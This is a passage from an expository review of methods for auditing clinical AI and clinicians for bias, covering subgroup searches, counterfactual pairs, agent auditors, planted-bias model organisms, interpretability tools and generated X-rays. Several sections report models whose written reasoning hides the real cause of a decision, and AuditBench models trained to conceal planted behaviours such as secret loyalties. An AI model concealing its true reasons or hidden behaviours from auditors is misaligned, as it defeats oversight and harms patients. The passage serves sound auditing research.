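FairLens and AFISP can find only groups that the records describe. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this limit by grouping chest X-rays using the images themselves and the audited model's predictions about whether the heart was enlarged. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 resulting groups, but only from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded facts such as sex, race and the angle of the X-ray.

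Part of that wider range comes from how the program formed the groups. It used the model's own predictions to form the worst group, where the model called almost every heart enlarged. So the 61% accuracy there is roughly the share of those patients whose hearts were enlarged. Other groups are more informative. One with poor accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers, which an auditor might not have thought to check. Two others looked alike in every recorded respect, yet the model caught 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. A radiologist would have to look at the images to find out why.

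*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) describes its search as a way to decide what to investigate, which cannot by itself establish that a model is biased. The same caution applies to the other searches. An auditor who finds a suspicious group should write down its definition and test it on new patients, because the search picked the worst results out of many.

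### Having a language model propose the biases

Searches through records compare different patients, who may differ in ways nobody recorded. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) instead automated the creation of counterfactual pairs, including the choice of which detail to change within each pair. They tested seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions. None of these tasks is clinical, but the method needs only a set of written cases and a yes-or-no decision, so a hospital could apply it to admissions from the emergency department.

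1. A program groups similar cases and shows a language model 30 of them. The language model sees the cases without the decisions and proposes facts that might influence a decision.
2. For each proposal, the language model writes instructions for adding the fact to a case and for removing it. Another model discards proposals whose edits also change something else. This step removed 42% of them.
3. The program drops any proposal that the audited model already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to the original cases.
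4. The audited model decides both versions of a growing number of cases. The program applies a signed test, corrected for the number of proposals, and stops early when a result is clear or has almost no chance of becoming significant. Stopping early saves about a third of the queries.
5. Where the two versions got different decisions, a language model checks how often the written reasoning cites the fact. The program reports the influence only if the reasoning cites it in 30% of these cases or fewer.

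In one example, adding a sentence about a minority religion to loan applications raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. For one pair of applications with identical finances, the applicant's debts were disqualifying in the model's reasoning about one version and outweighed by good credit in its reasoning about the other. Only 12% of the responses with a changed decision cited religion, so someone who checked the model by reading its reasoning would usually have seen a sensible discussion of debt.

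The pipeline found the sex and race biases in hiring that earlier researchers had identified by hand. It also found influences that those researchers had not tested, such as Spanish ability in hiring, and English proficiency and a formal tone in loan applications. Patients' messages to a hospital vary in the same ways, so these influences would be worth testing in clinical software. All the sex biases the pipeline reported favored women, and all the race and ethnicity biases favored minorities. An auditor who tested only for the usual human prejudices against women and minorities would have missed these biases.

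To test how much the pipeline misses, the researchers gave a model secret instructions to favor or disfavor certain applicants without admitting it. The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 biases. It missed the other six because its check on the written reasoning wrongly counted ordinary financial terms as an admission of the bias.

A clinical audit should keep both the influences that the model states in its reasoning and those it doesn't, and label which is which, because a bias harms patients just as much when the model states it openly. The pipeline filters out the stated ones, which suits research on whether written reasoning can be trusted. It reported no biases for Grok 4.1 Fast in university admissions, mainly because the model's reasoning mentioned demographic facts so often that the filter removed 87% of the proposals.

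A clinician would also have to review the list, because Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or unfair. For a triage model, the pipeline might report that patients who arrive by ambulance get a more urgent rating, which is often reasonable.

The search also never tests an influence that the language model fails to propose, unless clinicians or patients add it to the list. In *Tell Me You're Biased Without Telling Me You're Biased!*, Adiba and Beheshti (2025) try to widen the search in medicine by combining language models with a knowledge graph, a map of concepts and the relations between them. They report that in tests on six models, this revealed more complex patterns of bias than other methods did.

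### Agents that adapt to the answers

A fixed test also becomes less useful once vendors can train their models on it. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called DAS, built to avoid this by having agents write new tests during the audit. Its bias tests covered 15 models and 415 clinical cases. Each model first answered the original case. An agent then read the case and the answer, and chose from four kinds of change the one it judged most likely to produce a different answer.

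| What the agent changed | Examples | Answers that shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Added a sentence that invites an error of reasoning | An appeal to authority, a memorable recent case | 81.1% |
| The patient's emotional tone | Angry, anxious, optimistic | 24.1% |
| The patient's identity | Ethnicity, housing, sexuality, income | 24.0% |
| The patient's language | Limited English, African American English, rudeness | 23.9% |

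Pan and colleagues write in their discussion that "simple cognitive or demographic cues" changed 81% of recommendations, but that figure comes from adding a misleading sentence. Changing the patient's identity altered at most 24%. The misleading sentence tests whether the model is easily led. Being easily led is a real weakness, since referral notes can contain bad advice, but it is a different problem from treating patients unequally.

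The researchers designed every stage to provoke bias, so neither figure estimates how often it occurs in ordinary use. Physicians screened a public collection for the 304 cases most likely to expose unequal treatment, and clinicians wrote the other 111 to bring out as much bias as possible. The agent then picked the most promising change for each case. If changing a patient's identity would alter 400 of a hospital's 20,000 decisions, or 2%, an agent that selected only those 400 for testing would report a rate of 100%.

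Some of the shifts may not come from the change. One of the models that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested had an instability floor of almost 24%, so an auditor would need to rerun the unchanged cases before interpreting a shift rate of that size.

Such agents are more useful for finding possible biases to test. If an agent finds that describing a patient as homeless lowers the urgency of one case, the auditor can make the same change in several hundred randomly chosen cases and count how often the urgency falls and how often it rises. This second test does estimate how the system behaves in practice. Writing new cases for each audit also makes it harder for a vendor to prepare, although Pan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could still train against the few kinds of change their agents use.

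### Whether an agent can find a planted bias

When an agent finds no bias in a hospital's system, the system may be unbiased or the agent may have missed the bias. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by training a known bias into a model and checking whether the agent finds it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) did this in *How to Train Your Model Organism* with three clinical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They trained some copies to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some to choose low doses for Asian patients, whatever the clinical evidence.

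The researchers kept the 163 copies in which the bias was strong and appeared mainly for the intended patients. They told the auditing agent, a larger open model called Gemma 4 31B, that the audited model answered medical questions and might or might not be biased. They also gave it ten of the model's answers, including three about the intended kind of patient. The agent could then send the model its own questions, including invented clinical cases, for up to 15 turns. It then described any bias it had found, and an LLM judge scored the description from 1 to 5 against the actual bias. The researchers ran each investigation three times.

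The agent identified the race bias most successfully, then the sex bias, then the age bias.

| Planted bias | Models tested | Biased answers whose reasoning stated the bias | Average turns used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low doses for Asian patients | 61 | 79% | 3.1 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis in women | 59 | 44% | 3.3 |
| Aggressive treatment of young patients | 43 | 9% | 4.1 |

Across the 163 models, the agent tended to score higher when a model's written reasoning stated the bias more often. The correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. In one case, a model chose the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man and wrote that genetic differences might affect his metabolism. An agent that reads this needs little further investigation to find the bias. The researchers had trained the models only on which answer to choose, so the reasoning came from patterns the original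 model had already learned. It may have learned a justification for adjusting doses by race but none for treating young patients more aggressively.

The correlation doesn't prove that the stated reasoning caused the success, because the three biases differ in other ways. Medical questions almost always give the patient's age but rarely mention race, so "Asian" is more noticeable than "23-year-old". The researchers reduced this difference by adding random ethnicities to the unrelated questions. Still, the result suggests that these agents mostly noticed what the model had written, and an agent that does this will do worst on the unstated influences that Arcuschin and colleagues set out to find.

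The agents also stopped early. When they could only ask questions, they used an average of 3.4 of their 15 turns, and none of those investigations reached the limit. A more systematic test would have exposed the age bias without help from the reasoning. To qualify for the study, a model with that bias had to choose the aggressive treatment for at least 60% of young patients and at most 30% of others. If an auditor asked about 40 cases, each with a young and an older version of the patient, the model would choose aggressive treatment for only the young patient in about 17 pairs and for only the older patient in about five. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. But this test takes 80 questions, more than five times the agent's 15-turn limit.

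All 163 models had a planted bias, so the study shows how well the agent recognizes a bias but not how often it would report one in an unbiased model. A hospital needs to know both, because an agent that always reports some bias would also do fairly well on a test with no unbiased models.

### Tools that look inside the model

Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit needs white-box access. Wang and colleagues tested this by letting the agent use one of three tools as well as ask questions.

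A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks the audited model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by the text that activates it. An auditor might then see that a feature labeled "dialysis" was active while the model read a note.

A *Jacobian lens* turns the activations in the middle of the model into words. It estimates how a small change in those activations would affect the model's output, and lists the words that the current activations make more likely. The list can include words that never appear in the answer.

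*Steering* changes a model's activations while it answers. In this study, the researchers measured the average difference between the model's activations when it played an honest character and when it played an untruthful one. They added that difference while the model answered, hoping to make it more candid.

All three tools helped the agent find the race bias. For the Asian patient whose dose was too low, the Jacobian lens listed "Asians" and "ethnicity" along with "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". The agent correctly described the bias as underdosing when it had the lens, but otherwise reported only that the model gave unsound or dangerous advice. The agent's average score on that model rose from 3.4 to 4.4.

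Steering made the agent worse at finding the age bias. One case described a patient taking valproic acid, but the steered model answered as if the drug were lithium. The agent then spent one of its three attempts investigating a possible false link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and it never tested age in any of them. Its score fell from 3.1 to 1.0, the lowest possible. A tool that changes the model can create errors the model does not normally make, so an auditor should confirm any finding from such a tool on the unmodified system.

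Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found much the same outside medicine in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An agent limited to ordinary conversation included the right behavior among its ten guesses in 35.5% of investigations. Honesty steering lowered this rate to 22.3%. The best tool, which had another language model write many varied prompts, raised the rate to 58.0% without access to the model's inner workings. Some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent, because it ignored the evidence, could not distinguish it from noise, or drew no hypothesis from it.

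These experiments weaken the case for routinely requiring white-box access, at least with current agents. They aren't conclusive, because a human expert might make better use of the same tools.

### Race inside two clinical models

An earlier study used such tools to examine biases that nobody had planted. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) ran hospital discharge summaries through two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and looked for the sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the best predictor was a feature that responded to phrases such as "African American". It also responded to conditions more common among Black patients, including high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

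The researchers then artificially strengthened this feature while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. The models' explanations never mentioned race as a reason, and one cited the patient's stress and anxiety instead.

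The experiment is striking evidence that written reasoning can omit a major influence, but it doesn't measure racial bias in practice. The researchers strengthened the feature far beyond its normal level, and chose that level partly by how many patients the model then judged at risk. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly as well as race. The experiment does show that the models represent race and violence together, which is troubling in itself.

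The same features were much less useful on realistic tasks. When the researchers asked a model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black, and switching the feature off reduced that share to 46%. But when the models had to assess real notes or decide on pain relief, changing the patient's stated race produced small, statistically significant differences, and switching off all the race features barely affected those differences. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better in four of five tests and overcorrected in the fifth.

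Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex cases, information about race is spread across many features and mixed with clinical information. So an auditor who finds no active race feature cannot conclude that race played no part. Changing the patient's race in the note and comparing the decisions is still the more direct test.

### Why natural biases may be harder to find

Planted biases are usually much larger than natural ones. The biased models in the study by Wang and colleagues favored the planted answer by at least 30 percentage points, while the clearest bias in *EQUITRIAGE* was a net difference of 4.4 points against women. An auditor would need about 470 counterfactual pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a signed test, so an agent that asks three or four questions has almost no chance.

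The way researchers plant a bias also affects how easily an agent finds it. In AuditBench, an agent with the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of investigations of models trained on documents that described the behavior. The tool helped much less when the models had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Wang and colleagues found that side effects of the training were also related to how much could be detected. Models with the race bias tended to reveal more about it, in their reasoning and through the Jacobian lens, if they had kept more of their medical accuracy. For models with the sex bias, the lens tended to reveal less about the bias if they had kept more of their ability to converse. These are only correlations, but they make it hard to predict how an agent would perform on a model that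 nobody had retrained.

A natural bias also comes from the same records and text as the model's medical knowledge, and Ahsan and Wallace suspect the two may be intertwined. A planted bias comes from a short period of extra training on a single rule, such as low doses for Asian patients. The agent then has only one bias to find, and the researchers can compare its report with a correct description. A hospital's system may have several weak biases that vary with the patient's complaint, and no one has a correct description of them.

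Hospitals can make planted-bias tests more realistic by asking for smaller biases and including untouched models. If the vendor allows further training, the auditor can plant biases of 5, 10 and 30 points in separate copies of the hospital's system, leave several other copies unchanged, and have the agent investigate them all without telling it which is which. If the auditor can only give the system instructions, a hidden instruction can serve as the planted bias, as it did for Arcuschin and colleagues. If the agent misses the 5-point bias in most of its attempts, then finding nothing in the real system is no evidence against a bias of that size.

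## Auditing image diagnosis with generated pictures

An auditor can change the patient's sex in a written case by editing a few words, but can't edit a chest X-ray this way. Image models can detect signs of race or sex in a picture even where clinicians see none. The dental audit described earlier changed only the prompt accompanying each X-ray, so it couldn't test whether the models responded to those signs.

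### Race in a chest X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image models to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

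The researchers could not determine how the models identified race. A model that received only the patient's age, sex, diagnoses and body build reached an AUC of about 0.65. After bone density information was removed from one set of chest X-rays, the AUC for Black patients was still 0.96. One-ninth of the picture was usually enough to identify race, and the models did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels. An auditor therefore can't hide race by covering part of a scan, the way a program can delete a name from a note.

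Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, asked three experienced radiologists to guess patients' race from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did barely better than chance, but the internal features of CheXzero, a model that had learned from X-rays and their reports, revealed which patients were Black with an AUC of 0.78. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), three other image models revealed race with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.78. If such a model misread Black patients' scans because of their race, a radiologist checking its answers against the scans would be unable to see the pattern.

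### Detecting race and using it

A model can encode race, meaning its internal features contain the information, without using it to make a diagnosis. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the Gichoya study, uses the usual test for encoding. The researchers trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays and then removed its last layer, which turns the features into a diagnosis. They froze the rest and trained a new last layer to predict race from the same features. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients.

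Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why this result doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on race. In an invented example, let D be 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and let R be 1 for a patient in group A and 0 for one in group B. Suppose the network computes two features:

first feature = D + R

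second feature = D − R

The diagnosis layer adds the two values and gets 2D, so the patient's group has no effect on the diagnosis. A new layer that subtracts the second value from the first gets 2R and identifies every patient's group. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a model that uses race must pass the encoding test, but that many models could pass it without using race.

*Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* supports this with three models that measure breast density. Race could be predicted about equally well from all three (AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83), whether or not their training images included women of different races. A model trained on one race cannot learn a link between race and density. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites similar evidence on chest X-rays: features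 from disease-detection models revealed about as much about race as features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. It concludes that the disease-detection models used race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all.

Other models do seem to use signs of a patient's sex and race. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work by the same team in which classifiers did this when diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. A finding about one model may therefore not hold for another.

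Unequal error rates don't show whether race itself affects a model's answers either. When Glocker and colleagues tested a model on a Boston dataset, it wrongly classed 25% of Black patients with abnormal scans as having no finding, compared with 19% of White patients. After they resampled the test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, the figures were 21% and 20%, so most of the gap came from the mix of patients. On a second dataset, however, resampling left the gap almost unchanged, and the model still detected 72% of Black patients' pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) compared with 78% of White patients'. An auditor has to change the image to isolate the effect of race.

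### Changing the picture until the answer changes

One way to audit an image classifier is to have a generative model alter an image until the classifier gives a different answer, then ask doctors what changed in the image. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did this with five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. They described the work in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and the final version appeared as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

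1. The researchers freeze the classifier and train a generator to work against it. The generator receives a photograph and a target score, such as a 95% chance of melanoma, and returns an altered photograph. Its training rewards it for reaching the target score, for fooling a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones, and for being able to turn the altered picture back into roughly the original.
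2. The generator makes two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant. The doctors compare these two with each other, so a flaw that the generator adds to every picture won't look like a cause of the classifier's answer.
3. The researchers discard pairs that don't get opposite answers, along with any that contain visible flaws.
4. Two dermatologists examine each remaining pair separately, without knowing which version is which. They say which looks more like melanoma and describe the differences in their own words. After 100 pairs each, the researchers turned these descriptions into a list of options, but the dermatologists could still add new ones.
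5. The researchers count how often each difference appears, and in which direction.

Unlike with a counterfactual pair, the auditor starts by choosing how the answer should change and then looks for what causes the change, so nobody has to name a bias beforehand. But the dermatologists can report only what they can see and describe, so they would probably miss a signal as hard to see as race in a chest X-ray.

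### What the skin-cancer classifiers relied on

Two of the classifiers came from phone apps, two were academic models, and one imitated the winner of a 2020 competition. DeGrave and colleagues tested each on 92 ordinary photographs and 100 images taken through a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin. The table lists some of the main features they found.

| What differed | Effect on the classifiers | Medical justification |
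|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Toward melanoma, except for one classifier on dermatoscope images | Dermatologists use it |
| Irregular pigment network | Influenced three classifiers on dermatoscope images | Dermatologists use it |
| More colors in the lesion | Usually toward melanoma | Dermatologists use it |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Direction depended on the classifier | Debatable: may reflect age or sun exposure |
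| Hair | Usually toward benign in dermatoscope images, sometimes toward melanoma in photographs | Debatable: may show where on the body the lesion is |
| Pinker image | Direction depended on the classifier | Almost certainly none: reflects lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin | Toward melanoma in photographs | No established use: may reflect skin tone, shadow or lighting |

The researchers could check the effect of pinkness directly, because ordinary software can change an image's color without changing anything else. They shifted the color of 20,260 real images. Making the images pinker lowered the melanoma scores from DeepDerm, an academic model, by up to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised those from Scanoma, one of the apps. Both results matched what the dermatologists had seen in the generated pairs. No comparable tool exists for most of the other features, so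 the evidence for them depends on the generator and the dermatologists' judgment.

Darker surrounding skin matters most for a bias audit. It was the second most common difference in the ordinary photographs, and it appeared most often with the competition-style classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the generator had changed the patient's skin tone or the lighting. They consider both worrying. Camera makers often tune their products to light skin, so a classifier that reacts to lighting could still treat dark-skinned patients differently.

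The counts don't measure how strongly a feature affects a classifier. A feature may appear often because it is easy to see or because many of the photographs contain it. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature still has to change that feature alone and measure the effect, as the researchers did with color.

### Changing apparent sex, age or race

A generator can also make the equivalent of a counterfactual pair, by changing a chosen attribute and running the classifier on the result. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) describes a test with 16 versions of each patient's chest X-ray, male and female at eight ages from 20 to 90. The researchers planted biases in pleural effusion classifiers to see whether their measures could find a known bias.

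For sex, the researchers raised the score of every female patient by one of three fixed amounts. A woman whose scan would otherwise have scored 20% would get 29%, 40% or 65%. For age, they removed training images so that effusion was correlated with old age. At the middle setting, an image with an effusion had an 81% chance of removal if the patient was near the bottom of the age range and a 9% chance if the patient was near the top.

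The age bias is the more realistic test because the classifier had to learn it from the images. The researchers applied the sex bias through the patient's sex label, so detecting it wouldn't show that the altered scans look convincingly male or female to a classifier.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) shows the pattern a working audit should produce. The researchers trained effusion classifiers with ten levels of planted bias toward one X-ray view (the position from which the machine takes the picture). The stronger the bias, the more often the classifier changed its answer when the generator changed the view. Random changes to the image had about the same effect at every level of bias. An auditor could run the same check for sex or race, which, unlike view, are protected attributes.

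Changing a protected attribute gradually gives more information than swapping it in one step. The generator in *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) makes 11 versions of each X-ray, from the original to a complete swap. A steady rise in a classifier's score across the versions is stronger evidence that the attribute affects the score than a jump at one step, which a flaw in a single picture could cause.

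### When the generated scan is wrong

Editing text changes only the words an auditor chooses, but a generator redraws the picture and can change other details too. If the classifier then gives a different answer, the auditor has to check for those other changes before attributing the difference to bias.

The generator may have failed to change the attribute. People can check this in photographs of faces. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), human annotators confirmed that a person's apparent sex had changed and that features such as hair color had not. Radiologists can't do the same for race in a chest X-ray, so the auditor needs another model to detect it. That model should not have been used to train the generator, because the generator may have learned to fool it with changes that mean nothing medically. *Understanding and evaluating computer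 vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) proposes using such changes on purpose, because they distort the image less than a generator does. They may help in training a fairer classifier, but they are weak evidence of how the classifier would treat real patients from another group.

The generator may also change signs of disease in the scan. In the Boston dataset that Glocker and colleagues used, 27% of White patients' scans showed a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 16% of Black patients' scans. A generator that learned from these images might remove some of the fluid when it makes a scan look like a Black patient's. The classifier's lower score would then be correct, and the auditor would wrongly report a bias. Although radiologists can't tell a patient's race from a scan, they can check for this error by comparing the signs of disease in both versions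 without knowing which is the original.

Auditors also have to test separately how well a generator changes race and how well it changes disease, because success with race is weak evidence of success with disease. In *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025), one version of a chest X-ray generator was better than another at changing race but worse at changing disease.

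Some changes are hard to classify as either attribute or disease. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* treats sex and lung size as separate influences on a chest X-ray. An auditor who makes a man's scan look female has to decide whether to shrink the lungs too. Shrinking them adds a difference in anatomy that may affect the diagnosis, but leaving them unchanged may produce a scan that resembles those of few real women. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise the same problem about race in written records, and a better generator will not solve it.

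The missing fluid is one example of a bias from the generator's own training data. Balancing disease rates across groups in those data would reduce that particular risk. A more general check is to repeat the audit with a second generator trained on another hospital's scans, since the two are less likely to share false associations.

Finally, the classifier may change its answer because the picture is artificial. To check for this, the auditor can run each scan through the generator without changing the attribute and count how often the answer changes. If redrawing a scan with the same sex changes 6% of answers and redrawing it with the other sex changes 7%, most of the changes come from the redrawing. The direction of the changes then matters more than their number, as it does with text. The auditor should leave out pictures that doctors recognize as flawed but report how many there were,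 because the generator may fail more often for one group.

### Auditing the training images

An auditor with access to the training data can look for likely shortcuts without generating pictures. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives an example with skin-cancer images from two clinics, one of which mainly treated high-risk patients. The clinics used different cameras, and one often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A classifier could learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer.

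Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present a tool called G-AUDIT that ranks such risks by two measures. *Utility* is how much an attribute reveals about the label, such as whether a lesion is malignant. *Detectability* is how well a model can read the attribute from the input. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high. The researchers define utility as

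utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here Y is the label, A is the attribute, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Detectability is the same formula applied to the attribute and a model's prediction of it.

In an invented dataset, half of the lesions are malignant, and each attribute divides the patients into two equal groups.

| Attribute | Malignant in each group | Utility | How often a model reads it correctly | Detectability |
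|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 80% and 20% | 0.28 bits | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| Type of insurance | 80% and 20% | 0.28 bits | 50% | 0 bits |
| Sex | 50% and 50% | 0 bits | 75% | 0.19 bits |

The clinic is the only shortcut the classifier is likely to learn. A classifier that recognized the clinic and ignored the lesion would be right 80% of the time. Insurance predicts cancer equally well but can't be detected from the picture, and sex doesn't predict cancer, though it can be detected.

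A model could also predict the clinic from the lesion, because most malignant lesions come from one clinic. When the disease affects the image, as it does here, G-AUDIT trains separate models on malignant and benign images to test whether they can still predict the attribute, in this case the clinic.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 skin images. The year of the picture and its original height and width ranked highest, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities of 0.86 to 0.89 on an adjusted scale. Image size can reveal the camera or the clinic, and traces of it remained even after the researchers resized every picture. Age had a utility of 0.035 but was hard to detect, with a detectability of 0.112.

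To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images and made it correlate with the diagnosis as strongly as the real attributes did. They trained a classifier on these images and tested it on others in which the mark indicated the wrong diagnosis. Its AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the mark was perfectly visible and the test completely reversed that correlation.

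The tool also works on text and tables. In 5,201 passages from medical records, clinical specialty predicted some kinds of stigmatizing language better than the patient's race or sex did. Specialty can still be a proxy for race or sex, because the obstetrics patients were all female and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black. A model that relied on specialty could treat groups differently without detecting anyone's race or sex.

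G-AUDIT can rank only attributes that someone has recorded, so it would find the ruler only if someone had labeled which pictures contained one. A clinician also has to review the ranking, because a real sign of disease would score highly on both measures. The tool identifies attributes that a classifier could exploit, but it doesn't prove that any classifier does.

A low score does not guarantee fairness either. Skin color had a utility of zero in the skin images, so G-AUDIT would not flag it as a shortcut. Yet of the classifiers DeGrave and colleagues tested, the competition-style one, which was trained on images from the same archive, was the most likely to treat darker surrounding skin as a sign of melanoma. Most patients in the archive have light skin, so it gives a classifier few examples of harmless lesions on dark skin to learn from. An auditor therefore also needs to count the patients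 of each skin tone in the training data, with and without the disease.

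## Auditing clinicians through an AI copy of their decisions

If a hospital withdraws biased triage software, nurses make the decisions again, so the hospital needs to audit the nurses too. Researchers have tested clinicians for decades using hospital records and invented patients. In a newer method, they train an emulator, a model that copies clinicians' recorded decisions, and test that instead. They can run the emulator on the same case twice.

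### Written cases, actors and records

The cheapest test gives clinicians a written case and varies the patient's race or sex. Young and Matthews describe an experiment in which half of the White medical trainees believed false claims about how Black and White people's bodies differ. Those trainees rated a Black patient's pain lower. Written cases let researchers control every word, but clinicians can't see or hear the patient, and no one is harmed if they answer wrongly.

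Filmed actors add a face and a voice. An actor can also visit a clinic in person, which tests the whole consultation. But each answer then requires an appointment, and an actor can't fake an abnormal blood test.

Records show what clinicians did for real patients. California Healthline's *Doctor's Race Unrelated to Disparities in Cardiac Care* reports a study of cardiac catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart to examine it. White doctors offered the procedure to 45.7% of their White patients and 38.4% of their Black patients. Black doctors offered it to 49.6% of their White patients and 38.2% of their Black patients. Both groups of doctors offered it less often to Black patients, but these rates alone don't show whether the Black and White patients were equally ill. Methods such as Jung and colleagues' risk-adjusted regression can reduce that uncertainty but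 not remove it.

In an experiment, a clinician who saw both versions of a case would probably notice the difference and guess the purpose. Researchers therefore usually show each clinician only one version and compare averages, so they can't measure a flip rate or say which clinicians were biased.

### The catheterization experiment of 1999

*The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999) is the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers hired eight actors, one for each combination of race (Black or White), sex and age (55 or 70). The actors wore identical gowns, made the same hand movements and read the same scripts about chest pain. The researchers also varied the type of pain, the risk factors and the stress test results, which produced 144 versions of the case.

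At two medical conferences, 720 primary-care doctors each watched one patient, estimated the chance of heart disease and decided whether to refer the patient for catheterization. The researchers told them the study was about clinical decision making but did not mention race or sex.

The doctors referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women. The figures for White and Black patients were the same, 90.6% and 84.7%. Schulman and colleagues reported both differences as an odds ratio of 0.6, and the press turned this into a claim that the disadvantaged patients were 40% less likely to get a referral. Odds are the number of patients referred for each one not referred:

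odds at 90.6% = 90.6 / 9.4 = 9.6

odds at 84.7% = 84.7 / 15.3 = 5.5

The second figure is about 0.6 times the first, but the chance of a referral was only about 7% lower. The two measures are close when an event is rare, but they differ widely here because referrals were common.

Three physicians, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, published a critique that July, which Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999) summarizes. Besides the odds ratio, they objected to comparing all women with all men and all Black patients with all White patients, because this hid that only Black women were referred less often. The doctors in the study had referred 78% of Black women, compared with 91% each of White men, Black men and White women. The critics also rejected the assumption that catheterization is always the best care.

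According to California Healthline's *Racism Link in Cardiac Care Overstated*, Schulman and colleagues conceded that the odds ratios had probably caused confusion, and the journal's editors accepted responsibility for the overstatement. The president of the Association of Black Cardiologists responded that the lower rate for Black women mattered regardless of how it was reported.

The critics were right about the arithmetic, and the gap between Black women and White men remains hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.004). The critics' claim that only Black women were affected is less secure, because the test for an interaction between race and sex fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Only two actors played the Black women, so something about them could also have produced the result, as the name Greg Baker may have done in the pain audit. The result held when the researchers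 adjusted for how friendly, intelligent or sad each patient seemed to the doctors, but such ratings can't capture everything about a person.

### The cost, and the effect of being watched

At ten minutes each, the 720 interviews took 120 hours of doctors' time. Schulman and colleagues planned to recruit enough doctors at each conference for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point difference. Detecting the 4.4-point difference that *EQUITRIAGE* found in DeepSeek could take about 4,000 clinicians, if each judged one patient and about half of the patients received the action. Doctors who attend conferences and volunteer for a study may also be better informed than other doctors.

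Clinicians who know they are being tested may take more care than usual, even if they don't know what the test is about. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) showed 50 American doctors a film of a patient with chest pain, either a White man or a Black woman reading the same script. An earlier study had used the same films and found bias in doctors' answers. This time the doctors answered 63% of the questions correctly for the Black woman and 47% for the White man.

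Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on a video call. They also suggest that bias in doctors' decisions may not be consistent. The study had 25 doctors in each group and asked four questions about one case, which is too little data to distinguish between these explanations.

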